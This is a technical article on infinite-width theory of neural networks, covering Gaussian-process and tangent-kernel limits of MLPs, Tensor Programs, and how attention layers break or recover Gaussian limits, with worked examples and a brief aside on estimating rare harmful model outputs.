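# Infinite-width theory of attention and transformers: what it predicts and where it fails

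## Wide random networks, their kernels, and the attention layer

Infinite-width theory describes what a neural network computes as its width, the number of units in each layer, goes to infinity. It starts from a network at initialisation, when the weights are still random. Such a network is easier to analyse when it is wide, because each unit adds up many small contributions, and the distribution of such a sum approaches a Gaussian. Since the 1990s, theorists have used this observation to prove theorems that give the exact distribution of a wide random network and, under some conditions, the course of its training.

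Many of those theorems concern the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest kind of network. Today's language models are transformers, which alternate MLP layers with attention layers, and an attention layer multiplies random quantities by one another in a way that an MLP does not. Only part of the theory carries over to transformers. This limit has some practical importance because a few AI safety researchers now use ideas from wide-network theory to estimate how often a model does something rare and harmful.

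### Why a wide random MLP is Gaussian

An MLP takes an input vector x with n₀ entries and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a weight matrix W. Between the layers, a fixed function φ, the nonlinearity, acts on every coordinate separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit or ReLU, φ(u) = max(u, 0). If zₗ stands for the vector that layer ℓ produces before the nonlinearity (its pre-activations), the network is

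z₁ = W₁x,  zₗ₊₁ = Wₗ₊₁ φ(zₗ).

Every hidden layer has n units. The weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and variance σ²/n, or σ²/n₀ in the first layer. The factor 1/n keeps the variance of a unit's input from exploding or vanishing as n grows, because each unit sums n terms with variance proportional to 1/n. Real networks often add a random bias to each unit, which would only add a constant to the formulas below.

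In a random network with one hidden layer, the coordinates of z₁ are independent Gaussians, since each is a weighted sum of its own Gaussian weights. Output coordinate i is the sum over j of Wᵢⱼ φ(zⱼ), where j runs over the n hidden units. Each hidden unit has its own incoming and outgoing weights, so the n terms are independent and have the same distribution. By the central limit theorem, the output therefore becomes Gaussian as n grows. By the same argument, when several inputs pass through the same random network, their outputs become jointly Gaussian. A random function whose values at every finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is called a Gaussian process, and its kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance of the outputs at x and x′.

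Neal (1996), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, established this for one hidden layer. In Bayesian terms, a distribution over weights is a prior belief about functions, and he wanted to know which functions it favours. He also found that if the outgoing weights come from certain heavy-tailed distributions, the limit is a non-Gaussian random function.

With more hidden layers the central limit theorem no longer applies directly, because at finite width the coordinates of z₂ all depend on the same z₁ and so are not independent. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by taking the widths to infinity one after another, so that each layer receives an input that is already exactly Gaussian. Real networks aren't built that way, but *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proves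 the result with all hidden layers growing together, at any relative rates. The proof requires the nonlinearity to grow at most linearly, |φ(u)| ≤ c + m|u|, which ReLU and the other usual choices satisfy.

There is a second way to see the result, which Yang (2019), in *Tensor Programs I*, uses and which helps later with attention. Hold zₗ fixed for two inputs x and x′ and draw only the next matrix. The next pre-activations are linear in Gaussian weights, so they are exactly Gaussian at any width, with covariance

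(σ²/n) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ(x)) φ(zⱼ(x′)).

This covariance is random because it depends on zₗ. But it is an average over n units, so by the law of large numbers it converges to a constant as n grows. The limiting distribution is therefore Gaussian even without conditioning on zₗ.

### The kernel recursion, with numbers

The constant on which the covariance settles depends only on the kernel of the layer below. This gives a recursion that runs through the network layer by layer:

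K₁(x, x′) = σ² (x · x′)/n₀

Kₗ₊₁(x, x′) = σ² E[φ(u) φ(v)],

where u and v are Gaussian with mean zero, variances Kₗ(x, x) and Kₗ(x′, x′), and covariance Kₗ(x, x′). The Gaussian process with the last kernel of this chain is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP). Nothing about the weights remains in it except their variance. Two people who draw different random networks of the same shape get different functions, but from one and the same distribution.

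For ReLU the expectation has a closed form, which Lee and colleagues took over from earlier work on kernels. If θ is the angle whose cosine is the correlation Kₗ(x, x′)/√(Kₗ(x, x) Kₗ(x′, x′)), then

Kₗ₊₁(x, x′) = (σ²/2π) √(Kₗ(x, x) Kₗ(x′, x′)) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

Set σ² = 2 and take two inputs at right angles, each with squared length n₀. In the first layer K₁(x, x) = K₁(x′, x′) = 2 and K₁(x, x′) = 0, so θ is π/2. For an input paired with itself θ is 0, the bracket equals π, and K₂(x, x) = (2/2π) · 2 · π = 2. The variance is the same as before, which is why practitioners choose σ² = 2 for ReLU: the nonlinearity removes half of the mean square and the factor of two restores it. For the pair, the bracket equals 1 and K₂(x, x′) = (2/2π) · 2 · 1 = 2/π, about 0.637. Two inputs that had nothing in common now have a correlation of 0.318. Repeating the step gives:

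| Layer | K(x, x) | K(x, x′) | Correlation | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 90° |
| 2 | 2 | 0.637 | 0.318 | 71.4° |
| 3 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 60.4° |
| 4 | 2 | 1.210 | 0.605 | 52.8° |

In a random ReLU network, the correlation between the representations of any two inputs slowly approaches one as depth increases, so the kernel of a very deep network barely distinguishes between inputs. Attention layers have a similar but more severe problem with depth.

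*Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) bounds the distance between a finite network and its Gaussian limit by a constant times the sum of 1/√n over the hidden layers, where n is a layer's width. Making every hidden layer 100 times wider therefore cuts the bound by a factor of ten. For plain MLPs, Trevisan had earlier proved a faster rate of 1/n. The constant in the 2026 bound depends on the architecture and has no stated numerical value, so the theorem does not establish that any particular network is close to its limit. Matthews and colleagues compared samples of 2,000 random networks with samples from the limiting process and found that the distance shrinks with width but, at a given width, grows with depth. They also compared Bayesian predictions from networks with three hidden layers of only 50 units with those of the Gaussian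 process. The two agreed closely on five of six small datasets. On the sixth, about the resistance of yacht hulls, they differed, and the finite network predicted better.

### Training: the tangent kernel and random features

A second kernel describes what happens when the weights start to move. Let f(x) be the output of the network and θₚ its parameters, p = 1, 2, and so on. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, defined the neural tangent kernel (NTK) as

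Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ) (∂f(x′)/∂θₚ),

the inner product of the parameter gradients at two inputs. It measures how far a gradient step on x′ also moves the output at x. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the output at any x changes at the rate −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) ∂C/∂f(xᵢ), where the sum runs over the training examples and C is the loss. This is an exact identity, but not yet a useful one, since Θ depends on the weights and the weights keep changing. If Θ stayed fixed, the equation would be that of kernel regression, a classical method with a known solution.

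Jacot and colleagues studied an MLP with a smooth nonlinearity, weights of variance one, and a factor 1/√n multiplying each matrix product. They proved that as the hidden widths grow, the NTK tends to a fixed kernel and stays there during training, provided the accumulated training signal remains bounded. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved a version for gradient descent with finite steps below a critical learning rate. They also showed that the result does not depend on where the factor 1/√n is placed, provided the learning rate scales with width to match.

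The limiting NTK has a recursion of its own. It starts from Θ₁ = K₁ and continues, with φ̇ for the derivative of φ, as

Θₗ₊₁(x, x′) = Θₗ(x, x′) · σ² E[φ̇(u) φ̇(v)] + Kₗ₊₁(x, x′).

The term Kₗ₊₁ comes from training the last layer, and the product comes from training all the layers below it. In the ReLU example, σ² E[φ̇(u)²] = 1 because the derivative of ReLU is one for half of all inputs and zero for the rest. So Θ(x, x) is 2, 4 and 6 at the first three layers, and the top layer contributes 2 of the final 6.

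A very wide network can fit its data while its kernel barely changes, because it has so many weights that each needs to move only a little. In 2019, Lee and colleagues measured this in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. As the width n grew, the relative change in the first and last weight matrices fell as 1/√n, the relative change in the matrices between them fell as 1/n, and the change in the kernel fell at a rate close to 1/n. This kind of training is called the kernel regime, or lazy training. Its hidden representations are effectively those of the random network. Other ways of scaling the weights and learning rates lead to limits in which the representations do change.

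One can also impose the standstill by hand. A random-feature model is a network whose hidden weights stay frozen at their random initial values, while training adjusts only the readout, the last layer of weights:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼ φ(zⱼ(x)).

The functions φ(zⱼ(x)) are the random features, and the model is linear in the coefficients aⱼ that it learns. Rahimi and Recht (2007) introduced random features in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* to reduce computation. They approximated a computationally demanding kernel with inner products of a modest number of randomised features, then ran a fast linear method on those features.

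The gradient of f(x) with respect to aⱼ is φ(zⱼ(x))/√n, so the tangent kernel of a random-feature model is (1/n) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ(x)) φ(zⱼ(x′)), the same average over units as in the derivation above. As n grows, it converges to the NNGP kernel, up to a factor of the variance of the readout weights. In the recursion for Θ, freezing the lower layers removes the product and leaves K. Lee and colleagues showed in 2019 that if a very wide network trains only its readout, on squared error and until it fits the data, theLaw of the trained network is that of a random draw from the NNGP conditioned on that data. When all layers train, the outputs across random initialisations are still Gaussian, but in general their distribution is not a Bayesian posterior.

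Fixed features did not hurt accuracy in the early comparisons. In the 2017 experiments of Lee and colleagues, with 45,000 training images from CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the best NNGP with the ReLU kernel classified 55.7% of test images correctly, against 53.1% for the best ReLU network trained in the ordinary way. But this result is not evidence about transformers, because both models were fully connected and nothing in their design indicated which pixels are neighbours, so neither had much of a representation to learn from.

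### The Tensor Programs master theorem

The argument for MLPs uses a fresh random matrix in every layer, but many architectures reuse matrices. A recurrent network, for instance, applies the same matrix W at every time step. Once W has acted on one vector, the result contains information about W, and given that result, the entries of W are no longer independent Gaussians. Yang built a general framework, called Tensor Programs, to avoid repairing the proof for each architecture. He writes a network as a short program in a language called Netsor, which has three instructions: multiply a vector by a random matrix, take a linear combination of vectors, and apply a function coordinate by coordinate. He then proves one theorem, the master theorem, about all such programs.

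In plain words: run the program once at very large width, pick any function ψ of the vectors that occur in it, and average ψ over the n coordinates. The average converges to the expectation of ψ under a limit law that one can compute in advance. In symbols, if g¹, …, gᴹ are the vectors of the program that come from the inputs, from matrix multiplications and from linear combinations, then

(1/n) Σ_α ψ(g¹(α), …, gᴹ(α)) → E[ψ(Z¹, …, Zᴹ)]

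with probability one, where α runs over coordinates and each Z is a single random number that stands for a typical coordinate of its vector.

In the limit law, a vector produced by a matrix multiplication has a Gaussian Z with mean zero. For two such vectors, Wh and W′h′, the Zs have covariance σ² E[ZʰZʰ′] if W and W′ are the same matrix, and zero if they are different. Here Zʰ and Zʰ′ are the Zs of h and h′. Applying a function to vectors applies the same function to their Zs. For an MLP on two inputs, with ψ(a, b) = φ(a)φ(b), these rules reproduce the kernel recursion.

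The theorem rests on several assumptions, and most of the trouble with attention and with trained networks starts from one of them:

- The entries of every weight matrix are independent Gaussians with variance σ²/n, and the coordinates of the starting vectors are independent draws from a fixed Gaussian. Trained weights are not like this.
- The width goes to infinity while the program stays the same. Depth, the number of tokens and the number of inputs are all fixed.
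- The nonlinearities act coordinate by coordinate and grow more slowly than the exponential of a square. This rules out almost nothing that people use.
- No program contains both a matrix and its transpose. Backpropagation needs transposes, and Yang left them to later papers in the series.
- A nonlinearity may also depend on scalars computed from whole vectors, as in layer normalisation, but only if those scalars converge to constants.

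Within these limits, the predictions are accurate at ordinary sizes. Yang passed two sentences through 100,000 random recurrent networks with 1,000 units each, and the joint distribution of the two final outputs closely fitted the predicted Gaussian. He also measured the gap between the finite-width kernel and its limit for four architectures, including a transformer, at widths n from 32 to 8,192. The gap fell as 1/√n. However, the theory behind that transformer divides the attention scores by d, whereas real transformers divide them by √d, and this is where the constants in the last assumption matter.

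### The attention layer, and the step that fails

A transformer processes a sequence of s tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. Each token i has a vector xᵢ with n entries. MLP layers process each token separately, and attention is the part of the network that moves information between tokens. The definition below follows *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi, 2025), but uses a separate letter, d, for the length of queries and keys.

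An attention head has three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. From them each token gets a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ. The attention score of token i for token j is the scaled inner product

gᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d.

The softmax function turns the scores of token i into positive weights that add up to one,

aᵢⱼ = exp(gᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(gᵢₘ),

and the head returns for each token the weighted average of the values, yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ. A layer has H heads with separate matrices. It multiplies the result of each head by a further output matrix W_O and adds up the H products.

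Now repeat the argument that worked for the MLP. Hold the inputs and the scores fixed and draw W_V. Coordinate α of the head's output is

yᵢ(α) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ(α),

a linear combination of Gaussians and hence Gaussian, with variance Σⱼₖ aᵢⱼ aᵢₖ K(xⱼ, xₖ), where K is the covariance of the values. For the MLP, the next step was to observe that the conditional variance is an average over n units and therefore settles on a constant. Here it is a function of the attention weights. There are s² of those, and s stays put while n and d go to infinity. There is nothing to average over.

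The attention weights would be harmless if each converged to a constant, but with the 1/√d scaling they do not. A score is a sum of d products of independent mean-zero numbers, divided by √d, so the central limit theorem applies rather than the law of large numbers. If the token vectors have squared length n and the weights have variance 1/n, every score has variance exactly one for any d. The softmax of random scores is random, so the variance of the output remains random in the limit.

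Suppose there are two tokens whose values are independent with variance one, and let a be the attention weight on token 1. For a given a, each output coordinate has variance a² + (1 − a)². If the two scores are equal, a is 0.5 and the variance is 0.5. If they differ by 2, which is not unusual, the larger weight is 0.88 and the variance is 0.79. All n output coordinates share the same a, so they are uncorrelated but not independent. Large values in a few coordinates suggest that one token has most of the weight, which makes large values in the others more likely. Widening the layer does not remove this dependence, because the added coordinates share the same a. The output matrix W_O does not remove it either, because it only mixes these coordinates.

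Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Infinite attention*, pointed out that this breaks both standard proofs. The method of Matthews and colleagues requires the output coordinates to behave in the limit as if they were independent, and Yang's requires their conditional covariance to converge to a constant. The output itself is also non-Gaussian. When Hron and colleagues plotted the output of a single random head with d = 1,000, the histogram clearly differed from the Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The two known ways to restore a Gaussian limit are to divide the scores by d or to let the number of heads go to infinity, and both change the layer in important ways.

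### Averages over weights and averages over inputs

All the limits so far hold the inputs fixed and treat the weights as random. Someone who wants to know whether a given model is safe has the opposite problem: the weights are what they are, and the inputs vary. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, borrow the names for these two averages from statistical physics. An average over the choice of weights is annealed, and an average over inputs for one particular network is quenched. Take the smallest possible network, f(x) = w·x², with one weight w and one input x, both standard Gaussian when random:

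The output at x = 2 averages 0 over random draws of the weight w, as it does at every other input. Averaging over random inputs x instead gives a value that depends on the network's weight, such as 0.5 for w = 0.5.

The probability of failure over random weights and the failure rate over inputs are connected, because averaging over both weights and inputs gives the same number in either order. Suppose width theory shows that a random network gives a harmful output on a typical input with probability one in a million. Then the failure rate over inputs, averaged over networks, is also one in a million. But this average is the same whether every network fails on one input in a million or one network in a million fails on every input. A developer about to release one trained network would like to know which case is closer to the truth, and can't learn this from the average over weights.

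The master theorem holds with probability one for a single run of the program, and so for practically every individual random network, but it averages over the coordinates inside the network for a fixed, finite list of inputs. It does not give the frequency of a behavior over the inputs a user might send. Judging the safety of a given model means treating its inputs as random, whereas classical width theory treats the weights as random. Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center study the simplest form of the problem with random inputs. Their algorithms use the weights of one particular MLP to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs without running any input through it, though their theorems still assume MLPs with random weights.

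## Two routes to a Gaussian limit for attention

An attention layer has a Gaussian limit if the variance of its output converges to a constant. There are two known ways to achieve this. The first is to divide the scores by d, which makes every attention weight converge to a fixed number. Yang proved the Gaussian limit for this scaling in 2019. The second is to keep the 1/√d scaling and let the number of heads H go to infinity. Each head stays random, but averaging over the heads cancels the randomness. Hron and colleagues proved the Gaussian limit for this case in 2020.

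Both theorems describe how an attention layer transforms its input kernel into an output kernel. Let the input kernel K(xᵢ, x′ₖ) be the limit of xᵢ · x′ₖ/n, where xᵢ is token i of one sequence and x′ₖ is token k of another (or of the same one). If the weights have variance 1/n, then the queries, keys and values each have covariance K.

### Dividing the scores by d

With 1/d scaling, the attention score is an average over the d coordinates of the query and the key:

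gᵢⱼ = (1/d) Σ_α qᵢ(α) kⱼ(α).

By the law of large numbers it converges to a constant. The attention weights converge as well, to constants that we can call āᵢⱼ, and this is what Yang's master theorem asks of any scalar that enters a nonlinearity. The output is then Gaussian even with a single head. The covariance between the outputs for token i of x and token k of x′ is

K_out(xᵢ, x′ₖ) = Σⱼₗ āᵢⱼ ā′ₖₗ K(xⱼ, x′ₗ),

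where ā′ stands for the limiting weights in the second sequence.

In a standard layer, every score converges to zero, because W_Q and W_K are drawn independently with mean zero and each product qᵢ(α) kⱼ(α) therefore has mean zero. The softmax then gives each of the s tokens a weight of 1/s, so every position receives the plain average of all the values, and K_out equals (1/s²) Σⱼₗ K(xⱼ, x′ₗ) for every pair of positions. Yang noted that the scores vanish, and Hron and colleagues pointed out that the layer therefore becomes global average pooling, which replaces the whole sequence with its mean and doesn't compare tokens with each other.

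The collapse toward uniform attention is already substantial at ordinary sizes. If the token vectors have squared length n, a score with 1/d scaling has standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.09 for d = 128. A typical head then splits its attention between two unrelated tokens about 53 to 47.

Yang pointed out that 1/√d scaling still suits queries and keys whose products average to zero, since the score then stays random and of moderate size. If the products have a non-zero mean, a score with 1/√d scaling grows without bound as d increases. Training can correlate queries with keys, which is why theories of feature learning use 1/d scaling again.

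### Tying queries to keys

The simplest repair is to correlate them from the start, by setting W_Q = W_K. The query and the key of a token are then the same vector, and the score gᵢⱼ converges to K(xᵢ, xⱼ) instead of zero. The limiting attention weights become

āᵢⱼ = exp K(xᵢ, xⱼ) / Σₘ exp K(xᵢ, xₘ),

and the formula for K_out stays as it was. Tokens now attend to tokens that resemble them. If all tokens have the same length, each attends most strongly to itself.

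Yang's example transformer goes further and uses one vector per token as query, key and value. It has a single head, no positional information, and a mask that stops tokens from attending to later ones. If A is the matrix of the constants āᵢⱼ, then attention together with the skip connection (which adds the layer's input to its output) turns the kernel matrix K into (I + A) K (I + A)ᵀ, and layer normalisation rescales the result. Repeating these operations gives the kernel of the whole transformer. This is the transformer whose finite-width error he found to fall as 1/√n. Yang lists the shared vector among the simplifications that could be removed by writing a longer program. But removing this one would change the result, because with independent query and key matrices the scores would go to zero and A would give equal weight to all the tokens that the mask allows.

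Tying also has drawbacks. Scores become symmetric, so the score from token i to token j equals the score from j to i, whereas a standard head can give a high score from a pronoun to its noun and a low score in the other direction. All heads in a layer also have identical attention weights, because the limit depends on K, which all heads share.

Hron and colleagues proved a further limitation, that no choice of constant attention weights can reproduce the infinite-width kernel of a convolutional layer. A convolutional layer computes the new vector at each position from a fixed neighbourhood of f positions, with separate weights for each offset m. Its infinite-width kernel is (1/f) Σₘ K(xᵢ₊ₘ, x′ₖ₊ₘ), which compares only positions at matching offsets. By contrast, according to Hron and colleagues, earlier work had shown that finite attention layers with enough heads can express any convolution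 and often learn something close to one.

The proof compares the two kernels between a position and itself. The convolutional kernel sums the variances of the f neighbours, each with coefficient 1/f. The attention kernel is Σⱼₗ āᵢⱼ āᵢₗ K(xⱼ, xₗ). For the two to agree whenever the neighbours are uncorrelated, each āᵢⱼ² must be 1/f, so each neighbour has weight ±1/√f. But then the product of two different neighbours' weights is ±1/f, so the attention kernel also includes the covariance of any two correlated neighbours. With f = 2, attention gives ½K(x₁, x₁) + ½K(x₂, x₂) ± K(x₁, x₂), while convolution gives the same expression without the last term. The result rules out a single set of weights that works for all input kernels, but not a coincidental match for one particular kernel.

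### Letting the number of heads grow

The second route leaves the scores unchanged. Hron and colleagues keep the 1/√d scaling and independent query and key matrices, and let n, d and H all go to infinity, at any relative rates. The output weights have variance proportional to 1/H, so the sum over heads stays finite.

Why this helps is easiest to see by holding the attention weights of all heads fixed. The output for token i is then Gaussian in the limit, with variance

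(1/H) Σₕ Vₕ,  where Vₕ = Σⱼₗ aᵢⱼ aᵢₗ K(xⱼ, xₗ)

and the a's are the weights of head h. With one head, this variance is a single random number. With many heads it is an average. The heads have separate matrices, so for a given input the Vₕ are independent draws from one distribution, and by the law of large numbers their average converges to the mean. Heads thus take the place that units have in an MLP.

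The formal proof adapts the method of Matthews and colleagues. It uses a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables, whose joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. The theorem requires the terms of the sum to be uncorrelated, their squares to become uncorrelated, and their third moments not to grow too quickly. The contributions of different heads meet the condition on squares, but the coordinates of a single head do not, because they share their attention weights.

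The scores themselves also have a simple limit. Within one head they become jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

E[gᵢⱼ(x) gₖₗ(x′)] = K(xᵢ, x′ₖ) K(xⱼ, x′ₗ),

and the scores of different heads are independent. The product form comes from the independence of queries and keys: the first factor is the covariance of the two queries and the second that of the two keys. The output kernel is

K_out(xᵢ, x′ₖ) = Σⱼₗ E[aᵢⱼ(x) aₖₗ(x′)] K(xⱼ, x′ₗ).

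This formula replaces the product of two constants in the 1/d formula with the expectation of a product of two random weights. That expectation need not factorise, so the negative result about convolution no longer applies. If each head picks one of the f offsets at random, and every position in that head puts all its attention on the token at that offset, then two different neighbours never receive attention in the same head. The expected product of their weights is therefore zero, which leaves exactly the convolutional kernel. Hron and colleagues use such a construction to prove that random scores can recover this kernel in principle. But the construction needs infinitely large scores, and the Gaussian scores of an ordinary random initialisation do not behave this way, so the result leaves open what a standard layer does at initialisation.

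Later work has taken the many-heads route. *Gaussian Process Limit Reveals Structural Benefits of Graph Transformers* (2026) studies four models that apply attention to the nodes of a graph, and all four need infinitely many heads for a Gaussian limit.

### The expectation without a formula

Using the kernel requires computing E[aᵢⱼ(x) aₖₗ(x′)]. For a ReLU layer, the corresponding expectation involves two Gaussian variables and reduces to an expression in the angle between them. A softmax weight depends on all s scores in its row because its denominator sums their exponentials. The expectation is therefore an integral of the product of two softmax weights over 2s correlated Gaussians, and it has no known closed form.

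Hron and colleagues estimated the integral by random sampling, with 2,048 draws, when they compared the theorem with finite networks. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) also estimates it by sampling, and uses the product form of the score covariance to avoid building the full covariance matrix. For a sequence of 1,000 tokens, the score matrix has a million entries, so their covariance matrix has 10¹². But if B is a square root of the 1,000 × 1,000 matrix K, so that K = BBᵀ, and Z is a matrix of independent standard Gaussians, then BZBᵀ has exactly the same distribution as the score matrix.

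For most of their experiments Hron and colleagues instead replaced the softmax. If the raw scores serve as attention weights, the expectation is just the score covariance, and the output kernel becomes

K_out(xᵢ, x′ₖ) = K(xᵢ, x′ₖ) Σⱼₗ K(xⱼ, x′ₗ)².

They first checked that replacing softmax does not reduce accuracy in finite networks, using CIFAR-10 image classifiers with four convolutional layers and one attention layer. With layer normalisation after the attention layer, the best validation accuracy was 71.7% with softmax, 79.0% with ReLU in its place and 79.6% with the raw scores. Softmax was therefore not essential in this setting, though small image classifiers with one attention layer are weak evidence about language models.

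The replacement matters more in the infinite limit than one would guess from these accuracies. The sum over j and l is a single number for each pair of sequences, so the layer multiplies every entry of the kernel by the same factor and no longer moves information between positions.

### Two tokens under each route

Take a sequence of two tokens with K(x₁, x₁) = K(x₂, x₂) = 1 and K(x₁, x₂) = 0, so that the tokens have equal length and nothing in common. The limits give:

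| Layer | Attention weights of token 1 | Variance of each output | Covariance of the two outputs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/d, independent W_Q and W_K | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/d, W_Q = W_K | 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.607 | 0.393 | 0.648 |
| 1/√d, H → ∞, softmax | random, mean 0.5 | 0.637 | 0.5 | 0.785 |
| 1/√d, H → ∞, raw scores | random, mean 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, both tokens receive the same average, so the layer erases the difference between them. With tied weights, token 1 has score 1 for itself and score 0 for token 2, so it puts weight e/(e + 1) = 0.731 on itself and 0.269 on token 2. Its output has variance 0.731² + 0.269² = 0.607 and covariance 2 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.393 with the output for token 2.

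With softmax and infinitely many heads, the two scores of token 1 are independent with variance one, so their difference D is Gaussian with variance two. The weight on token 1 is a = 1/(1 + exp(−D)), and the output variance is E[a² + (1 − a)²]. This has no closed-form expression even in this case, but numerical integration gives 0.637. The scores of token 2 are independent of those of token 1, so the covariance of the two outputs is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5. If raw scores replace softmax, the two outputs are uncorrelated, as the inputs were.

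All four limits are Gaussian, but they differ in how much the layer mixes its tokens. A statement about "the" Gaussian process of a transformer is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the scaling, the relation between W_Q and W_K, and the function applied to the scores.

### How the kernels performed

Hron and colleagues also used the kernels as classifiers. For CIFAR-10, they took the limit of a network with eight convolutional layers, one attention layer and a final linear layer, computed its kernel on all 50,000 training images, and tested the predictor on 10,000 others. They had chosen the settings beforehand on a subset of 6,000 training images. The accuracies below are for the NNGP kernels; the NTK accuracies are within one percentage point of these.

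| What follows the convolutional layers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flattening (all positions kept separate) | 65.54% |
| Global average pooling | 77.85% |
| Local average pooling, the best earlier kernel | 80.36% |
| Attention with structured positions | 80.55% |
| Residual attention | 80.72% |

These 2020 results set a record for kernels with no trainable parts and no elaborate preprocessing. They beat the best earlier kernel by 0.36 percentage points, or 36 images out of 10,000. They beat flattening by about 15 points, but local average pooling already achieves nearly all of that gain.

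The design of the two attention kernels makes it even harder to credit the gain to attention. Both come from 1/d scaling, so neither tests the theorem about infinitely many heads. Both also depend on a matrix R of positional similarities, which is large for nearby pixels and falls off with distance. The structured kernel applies softmax to a mixture of K and R, so its weights depend partly on the image. The residual kernel, which scored highest, has the form αK + (1 − α) R K Rᵀ, with α a fixed number between 0 and 1. R supplies its attention weights, which are the same for every image, so the kernel blurs each image by a fixed rule and adds the result to the original. In smaller experiments, attention kernels without positional information did much worse. Adding more attention layers brought no significant gain.

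The results on text are similar. The experiments used pretrained word vectors to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, with 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. Fitting a linear model to the average of the word vectors gave 84.98% accuracy. Adding fully connected layers after the average gave 85.82%, and adding an attention layer before it gave 86.09%. The difference between the last two results is about 67 test reviews. The best systems of the time, which learned their representations, reached 97.4%.

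A smaller experiment suggests why the gain was so slight. With 3,200 training reviews and cruder, 50-dimensional word vectors, averaging alone reached 73.0%, the attention kernel 80.9%, and a convolutional kernel 81.0%. With the better vectors, all the models scored between 83% and 85%, and the attention NNGP was slightly behind plain averaging. So combining neighbouring words helps when the word vectors are poor, and convolution does this as well as attention. None of the experiments shows an advantage from letting the content of the input determine where information flows, which is what distinguishes attention from pooling.

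### The assumptions next to real models

Standard transformers use 1/√d scaling and separate query and key matrices, so the 1/d limits describe a different layer. The theorem of Hron and colleagues keeps the standard layer but lets its size, including the number of heads, go to infinity. Sakai and colleagues object that practical models have between 1 and 128 heads, far fewer than the embedding dimension, and they derived the non-Gaussian limit for a fixed number of heads. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 96 heads per layer, each with d = 128.

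Whether 96 heads are close enough to infinity depends on which outputs are considered. In the two-token example, the variance Vₕ of a single head has mean 0.637 and standard deviation 0.127, or 20% of the mean. Averaging over 12 heads reduces this spread to 6%, and over 96 heads to 2%. This fits the simulation by Hron and colleagues, in which the output of a random layer looked Gaussian with 100 heads but not with one. For typical outputs of one random layer, then, the objection applies to models with few heads and much less to the largest ones. This conclusion doesn't extend to rare outputs, because they depend on unusual draws of the attention weights, which an average over heads hides.

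The number of tokens may be a more serious problem. The theorem holds s fixed while d and H grow, but GPT-3 accepted up to 2,048 tokens, many more than it had heads or key dimensions. For a full input, each head's score matrix is the product of a 2,048 × 128 matrix of queries and a 128 × 2,048 matrix of keys, so its rank is at most 128. In the limit, the Gaussian score matrix has full rank whenever K does. The full score matrix therefore cannot match the theorem's Gaussian, although a small set of scores from the same head may be close to it.

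## The non-Gaussian limit of standard attention

With 1/√d scaling and a fixed number of heads, the variance of an attention layer's output stays random at any width, so the output's limit is not Gaussian. Sakai and colleagues derived this limit in a NeurIPS 2025 paper. The scores converge to Gaussian variables, and given the scores, the output is also Gaussian. The output therefore follows a scale mixture, a distribution that is Gaussian once its random variance is given. Hron and colleagues had already used this term for the output of a single head in 2020.

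### The limit law

Write Gᵢⱼ for the limit of the score gᵢⱼ, and suppose all weights have variance 1/n. In a layer that adds up the outputs of H heads, one coordinate of the output at token i converges to

Yᵢ = Σₕ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼʰ Uⱼʰ,  where the attention weights Aᵢⱼʰ are the softmax of the limiting scores Gᵢⱼʰ.

Here Uⱼʰ is one coordinate of token j's value vector in head h, after multiplication by W_O. Within a head, the U's are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance K(xⱼ, xₖ). The scores have the same Gaussian distribution as in the limit with many heads. Different heads are independent, and the U's are independent of all the scores.

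The values are independent of the scores even though both are computed from the same tokens. They are computed with different random matrices, and in a wide layer the tokens affect the distribution of either one only through inner products such as xⱼ · xₖ/n, which converge to the constants K.

This law is a special case of a more general theorem, which extends Yang's master theorem. Sakai and colleagues let the function ψ in that theorem depend on the scores too, and prove that its average over the n coordinates converges in distribution to

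E[ψ(Z¹, …, Zᴹ, G) | G].

This limit is random because it still depends on the scores G. For example, let ψ be the square of an output coordinate, cut off at some high value because the theorem requires a bounded ψ. In an attention layer, the mean square of the coordinates varies from one draw of the weights to the next, however many coordinates are averaged, whereas in a wide random MLP it is practically the same for every draw.

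### The proof in two steps

The proof begins with the scores, each of which is a sum of n products qᵢ(α) kⱼ(α) divided by √n. The products are independent for given inputs, but they all share inputs that come from a random network. Sakai and colleagues therefore use a central limit theorem for exchangeable variables, as Hron and colleagues did, but they sum over coordinates instead of heads. The products are uncorrelated because each has its own rows of W_Q and W_K. Their squares become uncorrelated in the limit because the variance of the products depends on the inputs only through averages that converge to constants. The same argument works for every weighted sum of scores, so the scores are jointly Gaussian in the limit.

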